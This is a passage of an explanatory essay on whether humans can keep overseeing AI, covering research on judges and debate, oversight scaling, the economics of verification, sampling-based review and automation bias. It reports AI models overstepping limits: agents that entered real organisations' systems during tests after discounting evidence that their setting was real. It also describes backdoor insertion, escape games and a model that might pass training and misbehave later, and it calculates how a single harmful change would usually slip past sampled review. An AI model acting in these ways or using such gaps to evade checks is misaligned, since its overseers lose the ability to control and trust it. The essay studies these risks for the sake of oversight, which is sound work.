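Here $c_{\text{observed}}$ is the share of questions on which two models are both right or both wrong, and $c_{\text{expected}}$ is the share expected by chance. Two models that are each right 90% of the time would match on 82% of questions by chance. If they actually match on 91%, $k$ is 0.5. Each model is then wrong on 55% of the questions the other gets wrong, instead of 10%, so one model checking the other would miss more than half of its errors.

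Goel and colleagues found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable, and that model judges favour models similar to themselves, even after allowing for accuracy. For example, one Qwen judge estimated that a small Qwen model was right 71% of the time and a larger Llama model 67%, but on a multiple-choice version of the test, the Qwen model scored 41% and the Llama model 51%. Using a judge from another company may not avoid the problem, because models from different companies can have similar weaknesses.

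### Do people still add anything?

People who know that an AI is usually right may defer to it and repeat its mistakes, even though they would probably make different ones on their own. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, gave 192 people difficult questions about law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. They told the participants that the AI was right most of the time but not always. People were right 55% of the time on their own and 71% after questioning the AI, but the AI alone was right 75% of the time.

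Half of the participants first read the AI's arguments for both possible answers. They did better than the other half on the questions the AI got wrong, where oversight matters. But they also trusted the AI less in general, so their overall improvement was not significantly greater. In a second study, participants researched the AI's answers online and became more confident in them, including the wrong ones.

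Recchia and colleagues also reanalyzed data from Bowman and colleagues, who had found that people working with a model did better than either the model or people alone. On general knowledge questions, participants who had longer conversations with the model were less likely to be right. Many may have given their own answer when they knew it and deferred to the model when they didn't. This strategy doesn't require any ability to detect a model's mistakes, and it will work less well as models improve, because it depends on people knowing things the model doesn't.

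*Human-AI Complementarity* reports experiments that made deliberate use of people's remaining advantages. The task was to decide whether sentences written by AI were accurate. An AI with a search engine was right about 87.7% of 1,918 sentences, while majority votes among human raters were right about 80.6%. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, people did better, by 71.3% to 60.5%. The researchers therefore used the AI's verdict for the other 85% of the sentences, where it was right about 92% of the time, and the human verdict for the rest:

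$$0.854 \times 92.4\% + 0.146 \times 71.3\% \approx 89.3\%$$

AI assistance raised the combined accuracy to 91.3%, but only when people saw the AI's search results and selected quotations without its conclusions. When they also saw its reasoning and verdict, they did better where the AI was right and worse where it was wrong, so the gains and losses roughly cancelled out. Showing people an argument for each verdict, as in a short debate, made no clear difference.

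As the human raters gained practice, their individual accuracy without help rose from 75.1% to 82.7%. By then, the quotations no longer helped them, and seeing the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate. Dividing the work between people and AI according to the AI's confidence was still better than using either alone. An organisation would therefore have to keep testing which kind of help works. It would also need an AI whose confidence is low when it is likely to be wrong, because people never see the sentences that it gets wrong with high confidence.

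### What happens as the gap grows

Most of these experiments compare a few judges at one point in time. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how oversight changes with the capability gap, meaning how much more capable a system is than its evaluator. They had language models of different strengths play four games in which an overseer tries to stop a misbehaving opponent from succeeding.

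They rated each model with Elo scores, the system used in chess. If the opponent's score in a game is $E_H$ and the overseer's is $E_G$, the overseer's chance of winning is

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(E_H - E_G)/400}}$$

An overseer rated 400 Elo points below its opponent wins about one game in eleven. But a model that is 400 points better in general may not be 400 points better at every game. Engels and colleagues therefore took a general score from people's preferences between chatbots and measured how much a higher general score improved performance in each game.

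They then calculated how well oversight would work in stages, with a trusted model overseeing a slightly stronger one, which would oversee a stronger one still. Every stage has to succeed. Four stages with an 85% chance each would all succeed only 52% of the time. With the best number of stages for each game, and a general gap of 400 points between the first overseer and the final system, the estimated chances of success were:

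| Game | What the overseer has to do | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the true answer after two models argue | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the one player who is secretly eliminating the others | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Notice a hidden flaw that a model has put in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated story | 9.4% |

Oversight was even less likely to succeed against stronger systems. It worked best in Debate, because better judges picked the truth more often while better debaters gained no clear advantage. In Backdoor Code, greater ability helped the attacker much more than the overseer. Stronger attackers succeeded mostly because their backdoors worked more often, not because they were harder to notice.

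Even the figure for debate would be unacceptable for a system that could cause a catastrophe. Engels and colleagues point out that American rules require fewer than one aircraft fatality per 100,000 hours of flight. Their own estimates for oversight are rough because they extrapolate from the models of early 2025 and from games that simplify real oversight. Wang's judge-hacking experiments, in which a bigger lead didn't protect the judge, are another reason not to predict success from the gap alone.

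### Questions without an answer key

All of these studies scored the evaluators against known answers or clear rules for winning. People most need help evaluating work that has neither, such as a proposal for making the next model safe. Kenton and colleagues expect persuasive nonsense to be harder to recognise in such work than in mathematics.

Judges that do well on questions with definite answers may do badly on others. *SLMJURY* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) compared 16 small models as judges. Phi-4 was the best at deciding whether an answer was correct, but only ninth at rating conversations, measured against the scores of much larger models. The judges had a reference answer for the first task, so this was not a test of oversight, but it suggests that the two kinds of judging take different abilities.

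The capability gaps were also small. Claude Opus 4.5 judged Opus 4.6, which is only slightly more capable, whereas a person supervising a superintelligence would face a much larger gap. Human judges faced a larger gap in the experiments by Carro and colleagues, but the questions required knowledge more than long reasoning.

Few of the models had a reason of their own to mislead. Many argued for false answers, but only because researchers had assigned those answers, and the models couldn't choose the topic. Carro and colleagues therefore measured how judges do on average, while a hostile debater would look for claims that judges get wrong. Two debaters might also cooperate to deceive the judge, which Engels and colleagues left out of their experiments. The solver that Kenton and colleagues told to give wrong answers is closer to a hostile system, but it stopped giving them as soon as training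 rewarded it for stopping. A system that aimed to pass the training and misbehave later could have produced the same results.

Kenton and colleagues suggest that people may never have to supervise a superintelligence directly, because each generation of models could judge the next. The small gaps in capability between judge and model in these experiments would then be realistic. But if successive generations share the same blind spots, as Goel and colleagues suggest they might, a mistake could pass through every generation unnoticed.

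## Will people keep the final say when checking is slow and costly?

An evaluator, even one with excellent help, can control AI only if people ask for a verdict and wait for it. According to the argument from approval, people will do this because AI's work has little effect until a person or organisation buys, adopts or permits it. But checking takes time and money, and people who skip it can often get ahead of those who don't.

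### Why adoption is slow

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, compares AI to electricity and the internet. It separates inventing a method, such as the language model, from companies building products with it and people deciding to use those products. Each stage can move only so fast, so Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to transform the economy over decades. Narayanan's slides on the essay give the example of electric power, which factories could use fully only after reorganising work.

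Safety is one reason for delay. The essay describes a tool from Epic, a hospital software company, for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in real hospitals. Experiences like this make hospitals more careful about the next tool, but they learned of this problem only after they had started using Epic's.

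Organisations may also keep people in a job that AI seems able to do. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years. Narayanan notes in his slides that forecasters still expect the profession to grow for decades, even though nobody seems to have identified an ability in which radiologists outperform AI.

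In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor write that they think people can control AI without first solving alignment. Benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, they argue, which gives individuals, companies and governments many opportunities to intervene. An AI that redesigned itself to be more intelligent would still lack a licence to practise medicine or access to a bank's payment system. They expect more and more human work to consist of directing and supervising AI. In *Steering AI Beyond Automation* (2026), Unger and Narayanan add that AI need not replace workers, and that developers could put more effort into tools that make people more capable.

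Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to keep improving quickly but think human and organisational change will set the pace of its effects. Their example is medicine, where AI might speed up drug discovery but clinical trials would still take years. A company can't sell a new drug just because its AI predicts with high confidence that the drug works. They would still like trials to be faster, and they criticise resistance to self-driving cars, which they consider safer than human drivers.

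Drug approval is probably the best model for the argument from approval, because the law makes everyone wait for the verdict. Most uses of AI have no such requirement. A company can usually let an AI write its software or answer its customers without outside approval, and it can decide how much of the work to check.

The original essay also calls superintelligence, as people usually describe it, incoherent. It considers AI far more advanced than today's but makes no prediction about what might follow. Someone who thinks superintelligence is possible therefore can't simply adopt its conclusion. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, objects that gradual effects would not show that AI resembles earlier technologies. Slow adoption also doesn't guarantee lasting control. A bank might spend ten years testing an AI before letting it approve loans, then stop reviewing its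 decisions the following year.

### What people can afford to check

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that the need for human judgement will become the main constraint on the economy, but that companies will often respond by going ahead without it. Their model compares two costs for every task. AI is worth using if its cost, $c_A$, is less than a person's wage, $w$. Checking is affordable if its cost, $c_H$, is less than the most anyone will pay for it, $B$. This gives two shares:

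$$m_A = \text{share of tasks with } c_A < w, \qquad m_H = \text{share of tasks with } c_H < B$$

The difference, $\Delta m = m_A - m_H$, is what they call the measurability gap. Suppose an economy has 100 tasks. AI can do 50 of them more cheaply than people can, and people can afford to check 40, so the gap is 10 percentage points. The tasks might divide like this:

| | Affordable to check | Too expensive to check |
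|---|---|---|
| Cheap to automate | 30 | 20 |
| Expensive to automate | 10 | 40 |

The danger comes from the 20 tasks in the top right corner, which AI can do cheaply and nobody can afford to check. The gap is a poor measure of that danger. If people became able to check 20 more of the tasks in the bottom row, $m_H$ would rise to 60% and the gap would become negative, but the tasks in the top right corner would be unchanged. Catalini and colleagues acknowledge this, yet their equation for how AI drifts away from human intentions uses the gap and treats a negative value as zero, so it would give no drift in this economy.

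They calculate the cost of checking as

$$c_H = w \times \frac{t}{S}$$

where $w$ is now the checker's pay, $t$ is how long a mistake takes to reveal itself, and $S$ is the checker's experience. A programming error may show up in milliseconds, while a bad investment may take years. If an expert earns $100 an hour, a mistake takes 10 hours to appear and $S$ is 2, checking costs $500. An expert with twice the experience could do it for $250 at the same pay. But if that expert charges $250 an hour, the cost rises to $625. Better checkers can therefore make checking more expensive.

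In this account, people first adopted AI for chat, images and short pieces of code because they could check the results in seconds. That fits Narayanan and Kapoor's picture of cautious adoption. The disagreement is about what happens as AI takes on longer tasks, where checking costs more and automation saves more.

Catalini and colleagues also expect a shortage of experienced checkers. People learn to judge work partly by doing it, so a company that automates its junior jobs stops training its future reviewers. In the simplest version of the model, experience grows with practice and fades at a constant rate:

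$$\text{change in } S = \text{practice} - d \times S$$

Experience settles at practice divided by $d$, where the two sides balance, so halving practice eventually halves experience. Simulated work could replace some of what is lost. Murray, in *Seeing real value from AI depends on being able to verify its outputs*, reports research cited in the paper that found employment among younger workers in AI-exposed jobs had fallen by about 16%. Senior reviewers can also make themselves less necessary, because their corrections become training data for the systems they review.

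### Why a company might skip the check

Narayanan and Kapoor think the companies that develop and deploy AI should be mainly responsible for preventing accidents. In a passage quoted by Wladawsky-Berger (2025), they expect market forces to provide enough incentive in many cases. Catalini and colleagues think companies will often gain by deploying work nobody has checked, because other people will bear part of the risk.

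Suppose a company would save $1,000 by giving a task to an AI, and a check that catches every failure would cost $1,500. Without the check, there is a 1% chance of a failure that does $200,000 of damage, and the company would have to pay $50,000 of that.

| Choice | Expected gain to the company | Expected gain to everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the human worker | $0 | $0 |
| Use AI and check its work | −$500 | −$500 |
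| Use AI without checking | +$500 | −$1,000 |

The company does best by skipping the check, although this is the worst choice for society. It understands the risk but doesn't pay for all of the damage. If it did, using AI without checking would cost it $1,000 on average, and it would keep the human worker.

Customers could also reward careful companies, but only if they can tell which ones are careful. If checked and unchecked software look the same to buyers, a company that pays for checking has higher costs and can't charge more. Murray reports Catalini's warning that competition pushes companies to deploy systems early, while hidden risks build up.

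Catalini and colleagues give several examples of hidden risk from before the current generation of AI. In 2021 the property company Zillow lost heavily buying houses at prices set by an algorithm. Market forces worked there in a sense, since the company that trusted the algorithm bore the losses. But in the "flash crash" of 2010, automated trading left much of the American stock market without buyers for several minutes, which harmed many people who had not chosen the algorithms.

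The paper recommends making companies liable for the harm they cause and encouraging insurers to cover AI's work. An insurer that had to pay for failures would want evidence that somebody had checked the work. But liability works badly for the worst disasters. A company worth $10 billion can't pay for $1 trillion of damage, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it too little reason to prevent that damage, and nobody could sue after human extinction. For those risks, governments would need to require approval in advance, as they do for drugs.

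### How far to trust the model

These conclusions depend on a simplified model that treats pay and the budget for checking as fixed, although Catalini and colleagues accept that both can change. In the example, a law that made the company pay for all the damage would raise the value of a check from $500 to $2,000, which is more than the check costs. Companies in the top right corner of the table would then move some tasks to the left and others back to people.

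The model also assumes that more computing power makes every task cheaper to automate. In the simple version, the share of tasks that AI does more cheaply than people is

$$m_A = \min(1, \; w \times K)$$

where $K$ stands for computing power and the knowledge that AI can draw on. With enough of it, the share must reach 100%. Reed, who thinks AI has to learn many jobs through slow deployment, would reject this. The formula assumes that no task stays out of reach, so it can't be evidence for that claim.

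Tying the cost of checking to the time before a mistake appears is reasonable for an investment but less so for a bridge, because an engineer can check the calculations without waiting years to see whether the bridge fails. Catalini and colleagues allow for this by assuming that experience and better monitoring tools shorten the wait. How much they shorten it has to be measured and will differ between tasks.

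The paper gives an especially pessimistic account of using AI to check AI. It predicts that companies will try this because it is cheap, and it multiplies the rate of drift by a penalty for shared blind spots, which it assumes is much greater than one. AI models do share many mistakes, but AI-assisted review has also made some judges more accurate, so the size of the penalty matters a great deal. The paper's mathematical model explains why companies might stop checking and how the resulting damage could stay hidden, but it doesn't establish how common either will be.

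### Ten thousand changes a day

An organisation that can't check everything can still check a sample. Suppose AI agents make 10,000 changes to a company's software each day, and human reviewers examine 2,000 of them, chosen at random. Even if the reviewers recognise every harmful change they see, a single harmful change has an 80% chance of escaping review.

If there are ten harmful changes, the chance that all of them escape is about $0.8^{10}$, or 11%, so the reviewers catch at least one with a probability of 89%. In general, if reviewers would catch any one harmful change with probability $s$, and there are $k$ of them,

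$$P(\text{at least one caught}) \approx 1 - (1 - s)^k$$

The last column of this table shows the results if reviewers recognise only half of the harmful changes they examine, which lowers $s$ from 20% to 10%.

| Harmful changes | Perfect reviewers catch at least one | Reviewers who miss half catch at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 10% |
| 3 | 49% | 27% |
| 10 | 89% | 65% |
| 20 | 99% | 88% |

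Sampling therefore protects against repeated misconduct much better than against a single decisive act. An agent that slipped in one harmful change a day would probably be discovered within a week, and the company could then stop it and search its earlier work. An agent that needed only one change, such as a hidden way into the company's network, would have a four-in-five chance of success. To reduce that chance to 5%, the reviewers would have to examine 9,500 changes a day.

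Catching one change out of ten leaves up to nine in place. The discovery is useful because people then know that something is wrong, but its value depends on what they do next. A company that corrects only that change and carries on has gained very little.

A better approach is to check the most dangerous work first. Suppose 200 of the 10,000 changes affect passwords, payments or the controls on the AI itself. The reviewers could examine all 200 and a random 1,800 of the rest. A harmful change to a critical system would then never get past a perfect reviewer, while one elsewhere would escape 82% of the time instead of 80%. That small increase is well worth accepting, and the approach illustrates Narayanan and Kapoor's point that organisations can choose what to delegate. But people would have to know in advance which changes are critical, and attackers often enter through a part of the system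 that nobody considered important.

### When the action comes before the verdict

Human review can prevent an action from causing harm only if it happens before the action takes effect. A publisher can reject a manuscript before the public reads it, but a company that checks its AI's emails at the end of each week can't take back the ones already sent.

In several incidents in 2026, AI agents acted before anyone had judged what they were doing. Anthropic disclosed that its models had entered real organisations' computer systems during security tests. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published in September, the company explained that the test instructions described a simulation, but a setup error had connected the models to the internet. The models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and continued the task. Anthropic called this reckless and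 found no attempt to conceal it.

People had approved the tests but not the intrusions. An agent may take thousands of steps after a person agrees to a task, and the person's judgement covers only the steps they foresaw or the system submits for approval. These models could carry out the intrusions without deceiving an evaluator or producing work that anyone valued.

The incidents also complicate the claim that risks arise at deployment. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, point out that recent incidents involved unreleased models, so rules that apply only from release would not have covered them. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that connecting a model to the internet is a kind of deployment, whatever the developer calls it, and that the remedy lies outside the model, in a properly isolated network. That is a good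 answer, but it means people have to set the limits correctly before the agent starts, because their verdict on its work will come too late.

### Do human reviewers really check?

The sampling example assumed that reviewers pay full attention. Automation bias is the tendency to trust an automated system's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick asked students to monitor gauges in a simple flight simulation. Some had a computer aid that was usually reliable but failed to mention certain events. Both groups had the same information from the gauges, but students with the aid noticed only 59% of the events it missed, while students without it noticed 97%.

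Experts are also vulnerable to automation bias. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify breast scans after seeing a suggestion that supposedly came from an AI. Some of the suggestions were deliberately wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
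| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

Experience helped a lot, which supports Catalini's worry about losing the jobs where people gain it. But even the very experienced radiologists were wrong more often than right when the AI's suggestion was wrong. If a hospital required a radiologist to approve every AI diagnosis, a human would make the final decision in each case, but many of the AI's mistakes would still get through.

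Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act is meant to make human oversight effective for systems that the law classes as high-risk, such as those that select job applicants or assess creditworthiness. Designers must make it possible for the people overseeing a system to understand what it can and can't do, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. The article also names automation bias and requires that these people be able to remain aware of it.

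However, being aware of a bias doesn't remove it, and the article generally doesn't require anyone to examine each decision. An exception is the use of AI to identify people from their faces or other physical features, where two people usually have to confirm a match. Bodkin and colleagues add that the law doesn't clearly specify how much the overseers must understand. The duty was due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has postponed it to 2 December 2027 for most high-risk uses, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. The law and its delay illustrate both sides of the institutional argument, since a government can postpone a requirement for human control as well as impose one.

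### Auditing what researchers understand

Human judgement may matter most inside the AI companies, because their systems help to build the next generation. Bodkin and colleagues write that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google report that AI writes at least 75% of their new code. Anthropic reported in August 2026 that Claude "leads" 26% of its research and development work, meaning that Claude completes most of a task from a general request while a person supervises and approves the result. A person can supervise and approve a result without understanding it. The OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam has written of barely looking at raw code any more.

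Bodkin and colleagues looked for signs of this shift in public software projects run by 224 organisations involved in AI. Between early 2024 and mid-2026, the typical regular contributor's code output nearly tripled. Human reviewers' comments per thousand lines fell to 36% of their earlier level for changes with signs of AI use, and to 46% for other changes. Accounts that submitted hundreds of changes in three months received the least attention. People reviewed about half of these accounts' changes at the start of the period and fewer than 30% by the end.

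Comments are only a rough measure of attention. There was so much more code that the total number of comments may not have fallen, and a reviewer can understand a change without commenting on it. Outside the very busy accounts, the share of changes that received some human review stayed fairly high, at around 80% for changes with no sign of AI. The results suggest reviewers are spreading their attention more thinly, but public projects may differ from the private work of AI companies.

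Their proposal, published in October 2026, would test whether people understand the work they approve. In a comprehension audit, independent experts choose and study a piece of research, such as an experiment or a change to how a company trains its models. They then question the people responsible, at short notice, in a meeting of perhaps 90 minutes that resembles the oral exam for a doctorate. The researchers may use AI to find and display their work but not to answer the questions. Each important aspect must have at least one researcher who can explain it, including why they designed it that way and how it can fail.

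If the researchers can't, the company has to pause development of that work and the release of any system that depends on it until they show that they have filled the gap. Repeated failures could stop the whole unit from releasing anything. The researchers can appeal, and Bodkin and colleagues want companies to protect them from punishment so that they have less reason to hide what they don't know.

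The pause addresses the incentive that Catalini and colleagues describe. A company saves time at first by letting its researchers approve work they don't understand, but an audit could then delay its next model, so the company has a reason to pay for understanding the work. Bodkin and colleagues also cite a 1996 experiment in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and showed less automation bias.

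The same arithmetic applies to the audits, because they also rely on sampling. If researchers have lost track of a quarter of their work, 17 random audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one case. If they have lost track of only 5%, the company would need 90 audits for the same chance. A few audits can therefore reveal a widespread loss of understanding, but they would probably miss a single piece of work that nobody understood.

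No AI company has tried the method yet. Auditors may be reluctant to fail a company that pays them or gives them access, and companies competing to release the next model may weaken the rules. Bodkin and colleagues think laws requiring external audits would be the best protection. A team could also pass the audit and still release a dangerous system. The auditors don't ask researchers to explain why a model behaves as it does, because nobody in the field can fully do that. And someone who understands a program's design may overlook a flaw that an AI has hidden in it.

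### Losing influence without a takeover

Human approval could also remain in place but gradually stop mattering, as Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They think economies, governments and cultures have served people fairly well partly because they needed people. Companies need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers and soldiers. A government that mistreats its citizens may face strikes, lower tax revenue or an army that refuses to fight.

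If AI does most of the work, this dependence weakens. A state that gets its revenue from AI companies has less reason to educate its citizens or listen to them, much as some governments with large oil revenues depend little on taxing their people. People could still vote and shop, but their choices would have less effect. The changes could also reinforce one another. Companies that earned money without human workers could use it to influence laws and the media in ways that make it easier to replace more people.

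People can lose the final say without any AI deceiving them or seizing power. A manager may be free to reject any recommendation from the company's AI. But if rejecting one takes a week of study, rival companies accept such recommendations at once, and the AI is usually right, the manager will soon approve nearly everything. Each approval is voluntary and may even be sensible, but the manager is left with a veto that takes too long to use. Under the argument from approval, each of these decisions still counts as evidence of human control.

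Critics reply that the danger largely disappears if AI systems are loyal to their users. A citizen with a brilliant and trustworthy adviser would learn of the loss of influence in time and could get help resisting it. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that this would be enough, because the problem comes from competition. The manager's adviser might explain the situation perfectly, but the company would still lose business if it alone slowed down. Loyal advisers could help people negotiate a common rule, but someone would have to enforce it.

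Another objection is that people often keep their rights after their work stops being needed. Retired people in rich countries produce little, yet they vote, own a great deal of property and receive pensions. If people owned the AI companies, or taxed them through elected governments, they might remain in charge without working. But retired people live among workers who have parents and expect to grow old themselves. Nobody has seen whether the same protections would last in a society that needed almost no one's work.

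Another reply, based on Narayanan and Kapoor's view, is that people can still change the choices this process depends on. Companies could build AI that helps workers instead of replacing them, and governments could reserve some decisions for people. *Gradual Disempowerment* also treats the outcome as avoidable. The two sides disagree about how strongly competition will discourage such choices, and the evidence from existing institutions conflicts. For decades, drug regulators have made companies wait for trials, despite the enormous profits at stake. In software, where no law requires a similar wait, reviewers already comment on far less of each change than they did in 2024.
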